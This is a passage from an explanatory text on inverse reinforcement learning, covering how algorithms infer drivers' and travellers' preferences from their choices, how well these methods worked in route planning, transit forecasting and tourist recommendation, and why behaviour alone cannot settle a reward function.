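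A wrong assumption about the road changes the estimated rate much more. Suppose the driver knows that a lorry on this road has a one-in-two chance of turning off after each kilometre, so staying behind adds only two minutes on average. The same 1,000 choices then imply a penalty of 3 for each minute and 3 for each close pass, or a rate of one minute per pass. An observer who wrongly assumed a one-in-three chance would estimate two minutes per pass, twice her real rate.

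### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which reward functions would make an observed policy optimal. Each action the driver takes must then be worth at least as much as every alternative. If the reward depends only on the situation, the immediate reward is the same for every action, and only the futures differ. Oh's lecture notes *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derive the condition

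Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

for every situation s and alternative a, where a₁ is the action the driver takes.

For a fixed policy, the value V of a situation is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. The weight on each situation's reward is how often the policy leads there, with later visits discounted. Each condition is therefore a linear inequality in the rewards, and a computer can search for rewards that satisfy all of them by *linear programming*, a standard way to find the best solution within linear limits.

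For a driver who always overtakes with care, the conditions are t + c ≤ 3t and t + c ≤ 3c. Together they put c between half of t and twice t, so she would give up between half a minute and two minutes to avoid a close pass. Setting t and c to zero also satisfies both conditions, because every action is optimal for someone who cares about nothing. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) note that this problem is general.

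Ng and Russell needed a further rule to choose among the solutions. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) describes this rule as maximising the gap between the best action and the second best. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* adds that a penalty favours simple rewards. Without that penalty, and with neither cost allowed to exceed 1, the gap for this driver is largest when both costs are 1. The program would report a rate of one minute per close pass, although other rates also fit her choices.

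The driver in the table creates a worse problem. She sometimes does each of the three things, and all three are optimal only if the costs are zero. Ng and Russell also proposed an algorithm that works from recorded trips instead of a complete policy, but they still assumed optimal behaviour. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis add that the linear program needs a good estimate of the policy, which is hard to get for situations the driver rarely enters.

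### Matching average attribute counts

The performance guarantee that Abbeel and Ng gave for their method rests on the weighted sum. With such a reward, the expected total reward of a policy is

w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + wₖμₖ,

where each w is a weight and each μ is the average total of one attribute over a trip, with later amounts discounted. Two policies with the same averages therefore have the same value, whatever the weights are. The driver in the lorry example loses 1.95 minutes and makes 0.56 close passes per lorry on average. A machine with the same averages would do exactly as well as she does by her own standard, whether a close pass costs her two minutes or twenty.

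Their algorithm brings the averages together as follows.

1. Start with any policy and calculate its average attribute counts.
2. Find the weights under which the driver outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if the margin is small enough.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, calculate its counts and return to step 2.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares the weights in step 2 to a classifier that distinguishes the driver from all the policies found so far. The algorithm then searches for a policy that the classifier would misclassify as the driver. An engineer can inspect the resulting policies and pick one, or the machine can draw one at random before each trip, with probabilities that bring the average counts close to the driver's.

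Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds. They also calculated how many demonstrations are enough, which depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of situations. With 15 attributes, about 19,000 demonstrations are enough, even in the worst case, to give a 95% chance that the policy falls short of the driver by no more than a tenth of the largest possible total reward. In their driving simulator, they used one two-minute demonstration for each style of driving.

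The simulated car travelled at 25 metres per second on a three-lane motorway, faster than all the other traffic. It could steer into any lane or drive off the road on either side. The 15 attributes recorded which of these five positions it was in and how far it was from the nearest car in its lane. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. The researchers ran the algorithm for 30 rounds on each style and chose a policy by inspection.

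| Style | Time in collision, driver | Time in collision, machine | Weight of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Keep to the right lane, leave the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Drive off the road on the right, return to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Keep to the middle lane, ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

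The machine reproduced every style recognisably, though not in every detail. When trying to hit cars, for example, the driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, while the machine spent 32%. The signs of the weights also make sense. The weight on collisions is negative for the drivers who avoided them, positive for those who sought them, and near zero for the one who ignored other cars.

The sizes of the weights are much less believable. In the first style, the right lane scores 0.024 more than the middle lane at each step, and a collision subtracts 0.077. Taken literally, these weights mean that a third of a second in the right lane would make up for a tenth of a second in collision. This calculation leaves out the weights for other distances, which the paper does not report, but no careful driver would accept anything close to that trade. The driver hit nobody in those two minutes,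 so the demonstration could show that collisions were worth avoiding but not how much the driver would have given up to avoid one.

### Probabilities for whole routes

Many policies can have the same average counts, and Abbeel and Ng's method does not say which of them best describes the driver. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose among them by *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a probability distribution is spread. Of all the distributions over routes that reproduce the driver's average counts, they take the one with the highest entropy, because it adds no preference that the counts do not require. It has the form

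P(route) = exp(θ₁f₁ + … + θₖfₖ) ÷ Z,

where each f is the total of an attribute along the route, each θ is its weight, and Z is the sum of the same exponentials over all routes. This is the logit with whole routes as the options. For the lorries, it gives the same costs of 1 and 2 as before.

A computer finds the weights by correcting them repeatedly. It raises the weight of an attribute if the driver accumulates more of it than the model predicts, and lowers the weight if she accumulates less. With all weights at zero, the model predicts that she will choose the three options equally often, and so average 1.33 lost minutes and 1.33 close passes per lorry. Her real averages are 1.95 and 0.56. The first correction therefore gives close passes a negative weight and lost minutes a positive one, as if she liked losing time. As the weight on close passes falls further, the model starts to predict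 too much waiting, and later corrections make the weight on lost minutes negative too. The corrections stop when both averages match, at weights of −1 per lost minute and −2 per close pass.

A road network has too many routes to list, so the computer makes two passes through it. It first works backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentials for all the routes from each stretch of road to the destination. Each turning's share of the total is the probability that the driver takes it. The computer then works forwards from the start, using these probabilities to calculate how often the modelled driver would use each stretch on average. This gives the average counts for the next correction.

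Ziebart and colleagues applied this method to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 attributes, including the miles on each type of road and the number of left and right turns. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403. Given the start and destination, the model's most probable route matched, on average, 78.8% of the driver's route by distance. The route with the shortest expected travel time matched 72.4%.

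Ziebart and colleagues fixed motorway driving at 65 miles per hour, which let them express the taxi drivers' weights for turns and types of road in seconds. Each road segment, for example, carried a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds on top of its other penalties, which counted against routes made up of many short roads. These trade-offs describe the 25 drivers as a group, and one driver may mind left turns much more than another. Researchers have since applied IRL to 110 million trips in Google Maps, according to Rawat and Rust.

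Ziebart and colleagues' formula for uncertain roads is an approximation that assumes chance has only a limited effect on behaviour. That assumption suits finding a route through a known network better than overtaking, which involves much more chance. Suppose a risky pass loses the driver either nothing or 6 units of utility, with equal probability. The average loss is 3, the same as for a careful pass. But the formula averages the exponentials of the utilities, which gives (1 + e⁻⁶) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.50 for the risky pass and e⁻³ ≈ 0.05 for the careful one. It therefore predicts that the driver will choose the risky pass about ten times as often. Rawat and Rust describe this as a bias towards risk-seeking. A 2010 version of the method, *maximum causal entropy*, avoids it by measuring only the randomness in the driver's choices, not the randomness of the road.

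### A range of possible utilities

The methods so far report one set of weights. In *Bayesian IRL*, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, the result is a probability for each possible reward function. An analyst starts with a prior belief about the driver's rewards and applies Bayes's rule to her actions, as Jern and colleagues' model did for single choices. The choice model is a logit for each action:

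P(a | s) = exp(ηQ*(s, a)) ÷ the sum of the same exponential over all actions,

where Q* is the value of taking the action and behaving perfectly from then on, and η is the scale.

Suppose the analyst thinks it equally likely that the lorry driver would give up two minutes to avoid a close pass or only one. In both cases, each minute lost lowers her utility by 1. If she stays behind the first lorry, the probability of the two-minute rate rises from 50% to 70%. If she pushes through instead, it falls to 10%, since a driver who minds close passes that much would rarely do so. If she stays behind five of the first ten lorries and carefully overtakes the other five, the analyst would be about 97% sure of the two-minute rate.

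Ziebart and colleagues objected to applying the logit to one action at a time. In their example, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share the first turning. The action-based model they tested gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each, while their own model gives each route a third. They add that the action-based probabilities change for the return journey, even though the routes are the same. Equal shares may also be wrong if the two routes that share a turning are nearly identical, because a driver may treat them almost as one, like the traveller with two interchangeable connecting flights.

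Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis treat IRL as *preference elicitation*, the older problem of finding out whether someone prefers one thing to another and by how much. They infer preferences from behaviour in a known environment rather than by asking questions, the usual method. They put separate priors on the reward function and on η, so their method estimates both how much the driver minds a close pass and how consistently she acts on that preference.

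The computer proposes a reward function and a value of η, calculates the policy they imply, and checks how probable the observed actions would be under that policy. It usually keeps proposals that explain the actions well and rejects ones that don't. After 10,000 rounds, the proposals it has kept show which rewards are plausible.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested this on randomly generated decision problems and mazes, averaging over 100 runs. The simulated demonstrators chose by a logit, so they made mistakes. Policies based on the estimated rewards consistently did better than the demonstrators, measured by the demonstrators' own reward function, even when the demonstrators were nearly optimal. Three earlier methods, including Ng and Russell's linear program, did not improve on the demonstrators on average. The test favoured the new method, which assumes that demonstrators choose by a logit.

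The improvement also depends on treating irregular choices as errors. If the driver pushed past those 24 lorries out of impatience she later regretted, a machine that never does so serves her better than her own driving did. But if she was hurrying to catch a ferry each time, the machine would have made her miss it.

### The same equations in economics

Economists had already worked on this problem. In 1987, John Rust studied when the superintendent of a bus company replaced engines. Keeping an old engine saves the price of a new one now but makes later costs more likely, so the decision, like staying behind a lorry, depends on the future. Rust extended McFadden's logit to sequences of such decisions, an approach economists call *dynamic discrete choice*.

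In Rust's model, the unseen factors behind the logit's noise change at random from one decision to the next, so the value of a situation has to include the chance that one of them will make some option more attractive. With the scale set to 1, it is

V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a),

where the sum is over all available actions. The probability of each action is again a logit, with Q calculated from this V.

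The difference matters if the lorry driver can reconsider after every kilometre. With costs of 1 per minute and 2 per close pass, the values are

Q(stay) = −1 + (2/3)V, Q(care) = −3, Q(push) = −6,

where V is the value of being behind the lorry. The solution is V ≈ −1.82 and Q(stay) ≈ −2.22, so at each decision she stays behind 68% of the time, overtakes with care 31% and pushes through 1.5%. Staying behind has become more attractive because she keeps her other options and may have a better reason to use one of them a kilometre later.

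Ramachandran and Amir's formula leaves this out, because it treats irregular choices as errors and assumes that the driver chooses perfectly afterwards. It puts Q(stay) at −3 and predicts that she stays behind only 49% of the time. An analyst who applied it to a driver who followed Rust's model would estimate her rate at 3.6 minutes per close pass instead of two.

Rawat and Rust's 2026 survey shows that maximum causal entropy IRL leads to the same choice probabilities and the same equation for V as Rust's model. Economists explain the probabilities by unseen factors, while computer scientists obtain them by maximising entropy. Both fields usually fit the weights with two nested loops. The inner loop solves the decision process for a trial set of weights, and the outer loop changes the weights to make the observed choices more probable. The inner loop is slow when there are many situations.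 In 1993, the economists Hotz and Miller found that, when the reward is a weighted sum, they could calculate the future values just once, from how often people had chosen each action.

Economists mostly want the weights so they can predict how people would respond to something new. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, where taxes on new cars had long been so high and changed so little that past records could not show what a lower tax would do. The study estimated what people wanted from their cars and simulated their choices under other tax rates. It predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

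### Copying the driver instead

A machine can also copy a driver's policy without working out what she wants. *Imitation learning* fits the policy directly to recorded situations and actions. From her encounters with the 1,000 lorries, the machine would learn to stay behind 49% of the time, overtake with care 49% and push through 2%. This method doesn't need a model of the road or the assumption that the driver is pursuing a goal, so it may be the better choice for a machine that will only drive on roads like hers.

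But those percentages don't show how the driver trades minutes against close passes. Suppose staying behind on another road delays the driver by six minutes instead of three, while the other two options are unchanged. A copied policy that treats the two roads alike still stays behind 49% of the time. If each minute lost lowers utility by 1 and each close pass lowers it by 2, the utilities become −6 for staying behind, −3 for overtaking with care and −6 for pushing through. The logit model predicts that the driver will overtake with care 91% of the time and choose each of the other options 4.5% of the time.

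Learning the reward can also require fewer demonstrations than copying the expert's actions. Abbeel and Ng tested this on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, where a few regions carried rewards and 30% of moves went in a random direction. A program that copied the expert wherever it had seen the expert act, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations than IRL to approach the expert's performance. IRL could do well in places the expert had never visited because it had learned which regions were worth reaching. The comparison favoured IRL, since the expert's reward was a weighted sum of the attributes the program used.

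Rawat and Rust describe a more demanding test with a simulated four-legged robot. One version learned by *generative adversarial imitation learning*, which adjusts a policy until a classifier can no longer distinguish it from the demonstrator. This version failed completely when researchers disabled two of the robot's legs. Another method, *adversarial IRL*, separates the reward from the effects of the environment in which the robot learned. Using the reward learned this way, the robot developed a new crawling gait on its two remaining legs. This separation is mathematically guaranteed only when the environment has no randomness and the reward depends only on the situation. Few roads are free of randomness, so a reward that reproduces a driver's behaviour perfectly on one road may still predict the wrong behaviour on the next.

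## How well do utilities learned from behaviour work in practice?

In *Personalized Driving Route Recommendations* (1998), Rogers and Langley of Daimler-Benz described a program that recommended driving routes and adapted to each driver. They observed that "drivers may not know themselves what they value most in routes", so they used comparisons between whole routes to estimate how much weight each driver gave to different features. They tested how well these weights predicted a driver's preferences, but did not yet have an objective way to test whether drivers found the recommended routes more satisfactory.

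A learned utility function may predict what people do in familiar conditions, predict what they do after conditions change, or lead to recommendations that satisfy them. It can do one of these and fail at another. For example, a traveller who always books the first hotel on a list is easy to predict, but her bookings don't show that she likes the hotels. A program that attributes her choices to the hotels' features will also mispredict them when the website changes the order.

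### Weights from ranked routes

Rogers and Langley's program described each route by its driving time, distance, number of turns and number of intersections. In a test on paper, participants ranked four routes drawn on a map for each of 20 trips in Palo Alto. Each route was the best possible one on one of the four attributes. Each ranking gave six comparisons between pairs of routes, so each participant supplied 120.

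The program went through these comparisons repeatedly and corrected the weights whenever they implied the wrong order. If someone preferred the fastest route to the one with the fewest turns, but the current weights gave the opposite order, the program raised the weight on time and lowered the weight on turns. The rankings were stated preferences, since nobody drove the routes, but participants never had to name a weight.

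The program's predictions on comparisons it had not been trained on were better than chance for every participant, but far from perfect. Trade-off rates differed widely between people, and some made no sense. One person's weights implied that an extra turn was acceptable only if it made the route more than 1,027 feet longer. Rogers and Langley blamed the selection of routes. Because each route was the best on some attribute, participants never had to choose between a short route and a longer one that was otherwise the same, so their rankings did not show that they disliked extra distance for its own sake.

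Rogers and Langley also planned to learn from the routes people drove, which would save drivers from answering questions. They expected this evidence to be less reliable, because a driver who leaves the recommended route may prefer another one or may be lost.

### Taxi drivers and the next turn

Ten years later, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, relied entirely on routes that people had driven. They reused GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, which they had already analysed with maximum entropy IRL. This time they added traffic reports and let the weights vary with the time of day and day of the week. They wanted to recommend routes, but found the quality of a recommendation hard to assess, so they fitted the model to four-fifths of the trips and tested its predictions on the remaining fifth.

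Given a driver's destination, the model correctly predicted 93.2% of 55,725 decisions at intersections. The best method that copied earlier decisions at the same intersection predicted 86.2%, and random guessing 46.4%. The model's advantage was larger for whole routes. At least 90% of its predicted route, by distance, matched the real one on 61.0% of trips, compared with 44.0% for the fastest route and about 30% for copying.

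Copying did badly because the records contained few examples of any given pair of intersection and destination. A weight on motorway miles or left turns applies to every street, including those the taxis had rarely used. The study therefore supports learning a utility function rather than copying when a driver makes new trips on a familiar network. It did not test what drivers do when the network changes.

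One set of weights described all 25 drivers, although the team's survey suggested that people want different things. The team asked 21 students who drove regularly to choose among seven routes between two familiar places, in six situations such as rush hour, midnight and just after snow. No more than eight students chose the same route in any situation, and only six stuck with one route in all six situations. Four commercial map services recommended three different routes for the same trip.

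Ziebart and colleagues hoped that ordinary drivers would benefit from taxi drivers' knowledge of the city. But the taxi records reflect the drivers' priorities as well as their knowledge, and other people may not share those priorities. For example, a visitor might be glad to learn about a shortcut but unwilling to make six awkward turns to save a minute.

### 110 million trips in Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and reported that it improved route quality by 16% to 24%. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still described this as the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning.

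"Route quality" here means the share of recorded trips on which the person took exactly the route the model rated best. Worldwide, the fastest route matched 38.9% of car trips in the test data. Adding hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.8%. The learned model matched 49.6%, which is 6.8 percentage points, or about 16%, higher than with the hand-tuned penalties.

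The 24% figure, for mopeds and scooters, covers only nine cities and their surroundings because the team had no worldwide data for these vehicles. Results from the same areas show which parts of the model produced the improvement.

| Method | Car trips matched exactly | Moped and scooter trips matched exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
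| IRL, weighted sum of attributes | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| IRL, neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| IRL, adjustment for each road segment | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| IRL, neural network and adjustments | 50.3% | 55.6% |

An exact match is a strict test because the average car trip in the data crossed about 100 road segments over 9.7 km, and a model that got one side street wrong would fail. By a more lenient measure, the share of all segments in either route that appear in both, the worldwide figure rose only from 69.1% to 72.1%.

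The attributes included predicted travel time, distance, road surface, speed limit and road type. A weighted sum of them did better than the hand-tuned penalties for both cars and mopeds, which supports the case for learning weights instead of setting them by hand. But more than half of the improvement for cars appeared only when the model could also adjust the scores of individual road segments. Nearly all of the 360 million parameters are these adjustments.

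Such an adjustment is hard to interpret as a preference. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The hand-tuned method therefore sent people on a long, narrow detour. Drivers used the gated road, so the learned model gave it a large positive adjustment. This improves the directions by correcting for the map's error, but it doesn't measure how drivers trade time against comfort. A new road would have no such adjustment, because nobody has driven on it yet.

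The choice of IRL algorithm mattered much less than how the roads were described. With the most detailed reward function, Bayesian IRL, maximum entropy IRL and the team's new algorithm each matched between 49.9% and 50.3% of car trips. The new algorithm's main advantage was that it trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL.

The study met the standard of predicting behaviour in familiar conditions. All the trips took place within two weeks, and the team split them by date into fitting and testing sets. People had the app's navigation switched on during the trips, so some probably took a route because the app had suggested it. If so, the model partly learned the effect of earlier recommendations.

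Barnes and colleagues did not report whether users were more satisfied. An exact match means the app would have recommended the route the driver took anyway. When the two routes differ, the driver might prefer the recommended one or might already have rejected it, and both count as failures. The team also acknowledges that the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users really want, even after the data is carefully cleaned.

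The model learned separate rewards for different regions, and its predictions became worse when Barnes and colleagues applied one region's rewards to another. It did not learn separate rewards for different people, so a driver who hates narrow lanes gets the same route as a neighbour who enjoys them. They suggest learning rewards for individual people as a next step.

Besides a route, a commuter chooses when to leave work, whether to shop on the way home and how to travel, and each decision limits the next. *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning* (2025) extends IRL from single routes to such sequences of activities and trips.

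### A subway line that nobody had used

In 2016, Shenzhen, in southern China, opened three subway lines with 63 stations, which let researchers test whether learned utilities still work when the options change. Wu, Li and colleagues, in *Human-Centric Urban Transit Evaluation and Planning*, fitted a model to trips made before the lines opened and compared its forecasts with the number of passengers who later used them. The Danish car-tax study could not make this kind of check because it simulated policies that nobody had tried.

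A good forecast would have been valuable. At one of the new stations, only about 20 passengers entered every half hour, although many people took taxis from the same area before and after it opened.

The method worked as follows.

1. Divide the city into small squares and group passengers who travel between the same two squares.
2. For each group, find a reward for every choice of bus or subway line that reproduces how often people made that choice.
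3. Fit a second model that predicts these rewards from eight attributes, including fare, travel time, number of transfers and the time left before passengers have to arrive.
4. Add the new line to the map, calculate its attributes and predicted rewards, and work out how many people in each group will use it.

Nobody had travelled on the new lines, so the researchers had no choices from which to estimate the lines' rewards directly. They could still make the forecast by estimating the rewards from a trip's attributes, because they could calculate how long it would take and what it would cost.

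Wu and colleagues related the attributes to the outcome in three ways. The first was an ordinary weighted sum. The second, the *lasso*, also uses a weighted sum but shrinks the weights and sets some to zero. The third, a *random forest*, averages many decision trees, so an extra transfer can matter more on a long trip than on a short one. The researchers combined each method with IRL, with a logit that treated the whole trip as a single choice, and with direct prediction of passenger numbers. The table shows the forecast errors as a percentage of the actual number of passengers.

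| | Direct prediction | Logit for whole trips | IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 43.4% | 36.8% | 48.8% |
| Lasso | 36.7% | 32.1% | 31.3% |
| Random forest | 33.1% | 31.5% | 19.8% |

IRL with a random forest had the smallest error, 19.8%. For a station with 1,000 passengers, that means a forecast that is off by about 200, compared with about 315 for the best logit. But IRL with an ordinary weighted sum was the least accurate of the nine combinations, so treating a trip as a sequence of decisions did not help by itself.

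Wu and colleagues conclude that passengers weigh the attributes non-linearly, so the effect of an extra minute or yuan varies. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the lasso is also a weighted sum, yet it reduced the IRL error from 48.8% to 31.3%. The ordinary weights may therefore have fitted chance patterns in the old data that did not hold on the new lines.

The random forest made the most accurate forecast, but it was also the hardest model to interpret as a set of trade-off rates. The amount it implies a passenger would pay to save ten minutes can change abruptly from one trip to another. A transport planner who needs only passenger numbers can accept this, but one who wants to know how much passengers value an hour cannot calculate it just by dividing the weight on time by the weight on cost.

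The study met the standard of predicting behaviour after a change, at least for one city and three lines. The 19.8% may make the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers compared forecast errors for several sizes of square and found that 250 metres worked best. The method also takes the number of trips between places as given, so it can forecast that a bus passenger will switch to the subway, but not that someone will take a job across town because the subway now goes there.

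Wu and colleagues checked whether the estimated preferences made sense, without asking the passengers whether the estimates were right. For example, commuters from a district with cheap housing to one with many factories gave more weight to fares and deadlines, while those travelling between an expensive district and technology companies gave more weight to travel time. These patterns are plausible, but the researchers knew the districts when they interpreted the weights.

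### Sights that tourists would not have found

A recommendation that predicts a tourist's behaviour perfectly may be useless to her. Almost every visitor to Florence goes to the cathedral, so a program that recommends it will usually be right about where she goes, but she didn't need the program to find it.

Q-BASE, a recommender system for tourists, uses IRL to estimate what makes a place attractive. It groups tourists who visited similar places in a similar order, learns a reward function for each group, and recommends the next visit with the highest expected reward. Learning by group helps because most tourists leave few records and rarely rate the places they visit. A later version can recommend places that nobody in the data visited, because its rewards depend on the attributes of a place and the circumstances of the visit. The developers tested this version on recorded visits in Rome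 and Florence.

They compared this approach with two simpler ones. A popularity method recommends the places that most people visit, and a nearest-neighbour method recommends where people with similar visits went next. On recorded visits, both simpler methods were more precise than IRL, meaning that more of their recommendations were places the tourist visited next. IRL was therefore worse at predicting the next action, the opposite of the result for taxi routes.

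The ranking changed when the developers asked people about the recommendations. Users did not find the simpler methods' suggestions novel. Q-BASE was best at suggesting places that were both new to the user and relevant. The developers also built a version of Q-BASE that favours popular places. It had higher precision but lost some of this advantage.

This is the only one of these applications of IRL in which researchers asked users about the recommendations, so it comes closest to testing satisfaction. It still doesn't show that tourists would be happiest with Q-BASE. A visitor can easily judge whether she wants to see a famous cathedral, but a small cloister may be harder to judge from its description, and she may prefer a list of familiar sights even if she learns nothing new from it. She may also approve of a suggestion and then not enjoy the visit.

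*Point of Interest Recommendation* (2025), a review of research on recommending places, finds that tests on recorded visits often use outdated or biased data and that researchers make too little use of user studies. The Q-BASE results show why this matters, since a developer who looked only at precision would have chosen one of the simpler methods. The Q-BASE results also cover only a small part of a holiday. A program can learn which sights a traveller likes without learning how much she would pay for a direct flight or whether she would skip a museum to rest for an afternoon.

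### From the route to the style of driving

A self-driving car has to choose how to drive as well as where to go. It can't learn from route data how hard to brake or how far to stay behind a lorry, and would need recordings of a person's own driving. Abbeel and Ng compared their simulated car with its demonstrator, which shows how closely the car copied a driving style but not whether people would enjoy riding in it.

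To test satisfaction, researchers would have to have people ride as passengers and compare the style learned from their own driving with other styles, without knowing which was which. The comparison needs other styles because some passengers want a car to drive more calmly than they do. A car that copied such a person perfectly would predict her next action very well but give her a ride she disliked.

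## What can behaviour alone not settle about a utility?

A navigation program could record every trip a driver ever made and still be unable to work out her utility function, because other functions would have produced the same trips. *Identification* concerns whether unlimited data would be enough to determine a single utility function, and Rawat and Rust list it among the challenges that economists and computer scientists share. Some of the other functions differ from hers only in their units, which is usually harmless. Others fit every trip she has made but would lead the program to recommend bad routes on roads she hasn't driven.

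### Different rewards, same choices

As with the lorries, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no amount of further observation rules this reward out. An indifferent driver may happen to drive exactly like a careful one, so an algorithm that always recognised indifference would misjudge some drivers who do care. In practice, analysts assume that the driver wants something.

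Reward shaping, which many designers of driving rewards used as a training aid, produces alternatives that are harder to spot. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to add shaping rewards without changing which policy is best. Each situation s gets a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and the reward r for moving from s to s′ becomes

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

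where γ is the discount factor. The driver gains the potential of the place she reaches and pays back the potential of the place she leaves.

This changes none of her choices. Because she will have to pay back Φ(s′) when she leaves s′, the value of continuing from there falls from V(s′) to V(s′) − Φ(s′). The new value of an action is then

Q′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = Q − Φ(s).

Every action she could take in s loses the same amount, so their order doesn't change. Neither do the logit probabilities, which depend only on differences between the actions' values. The frequencies that revealed a traveller's weights in single choices therefore do not show whether a potential has been added.

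Ng and colleagues also proved that any other addition may change the best policy, unless the engineer knows more about the environment. They traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to such additions. Because potentials leave the best policy unchanged, engineers can add them safely, but an observer cannot tell from a driver's actions whether her reward contains any.

Even more utility functions fit the choices of a driver who always chooses perfectly. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out every change to a reward that leaves the best policies the same. If the driver takes the motorway every day, it must be her best route, but her trips do not show whether it is better by three minutes or by thirty.

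### A closed motorway

Suppose a driver travels from A to D and loses one unit of utility per minute. She can take the motorway to junction B in 10 minutes and then a road from B to D in another 10, or she can take a back road from A to D in 23 minutes. If γ is 1, B has a potential of 5 and every other place has a potential of 0, then the motorway to B is worth −10 + 5 = −5 and the road from B to D is worth −10 − 5 = −15. The total is still −20, so the motorway route still beats the back road by 3, and her trips fit both reward functions equally well.

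Roadworks then close the motorway just before B. Traffic has to leave at junction E, which is 10 minutes from A and 16 minutes from D. A route-planning program has learned a reward for each action in each place, and its reward for taking the motorway at A is −5.

| Route | Driver's utility | Program's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway through B, before the closure | −10 − 10 = −20 | −5 − 15 = −20 |
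| Back road | −23 | −23 |
| Motorway and diversion through E | −10 − 16 = −26 | −5 − 16 = −21 |

The back road is now three minutes faster than the diversion, but the program recommends the diversion. It still counts the bonus for taking the motorway but not the matching loss, which applied only to leaving B, where the driver no longer goes. If the program had attached the bonus to reaching B, it would have dropped the bonus after the closure and recommended the back road.

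The size of the bonus was arbitrary, because the driver's earlier trips also fit other sizes, including 2 and 500. A bonus of 2 would have done no harm here, while one of 500 would have led the program to recommend a diversion of more than eight hours.

A reward that is a weighted sum of minutes and close passes cannot contain such a bonus, because it has no attribute for being at B or taking a particular road. The Google Maps model can contain one, because it has adjustments for individual road segments. If it scores one segment highly and the next one badly, the two adjustments may cancel out and reflect no preference.

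### Watching people in more than one environment

The closure can also help expose the mistake. If only the size of the bonus is in doubt, each new set of roads narrows its possible range. If the driver takes the back road instead of the 26-minute diversion, the bonus is at most 3. If she later takes a shorter diversion that brings the motorway trip down to 22 minutes, the bonus is at least −1.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that most earlier research used data from one fixed environment and aimed to mimic behaviour there, which does not require finding the true reward. Amin and Singh wanted to find the reward itself, so they let an experimenter choose the environments. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like a square y on the way. The experimenter can find out which by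 moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when y is four steps away and x is eleven, it must like y, and the distances show roughly how much.

If the experimenter can change the environment in any way, a few experiments are enough to measure how much the agent values each situation relative to the best and the worst. The experimenter first finds the best and worst situations by offering the agent choices between pairs. For every other situation, the agent then chooses between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. Each answer halves the range of possible values, and the experimenter adjusts the odds for the next round. Ten rounds determine a situation's value to within about a thousandth of the distance between worst and best, and each round can test all the situations at once.

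Controlling an agent's environment would supply the numbers that drivers lack when they trade five minutes against a small risk of a crash. But nobody can expose drivers to real crashes at chosen odds, and Amin and Singh call such control unrealistic. They also proposed a method for experimenters with a limited set of environments. It picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions.

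They tested it on simulated mazes of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With only one maze, even the best combination of maze and settings they found gave an estimate that was off by more than 5 for at least one square. They report that adding mazes chosen by their method identified the rewards effectively.

Other researchers have asked when ordinary variation between environments is enough to identify a reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found that two environments are typically enough to identify it up to a constant for people who choose by a logit. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that a computer can check. Roughly, the two environments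 must differ enough that no set of potentials, apart from a constant, could cancel out in both. The data could come from one person in both environments, or from two people with the same reward function, one in each.

That last requirement is hard for travellers to meet, because they may value time as differently as the Prague taxi passengers did. An analyst who combines a city commuter's trips with a rural commuter's may mistake a difference in their tastes for a feature of the roads.

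Rolland and colleagues also proved that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward if some part of the situation, such as the weather, changes entirely on its own. A driver may hate rain, but nothing she does on the road changes whether it rains, so her choices reveal only how rain affects her driving. This gap doesn't matter for a program that plans her commute, but it matters a great deal for one that books her holiday, because choosing a destination means choosing its weather.

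The reward is easier to identify if it is a weighted sum of a few known attributes. Even a reward that the data does not fully identify can lead to the best policy in a new environment, if the remaining ambiguity does not affect which policy is best there.

### A driver who wants the opposite

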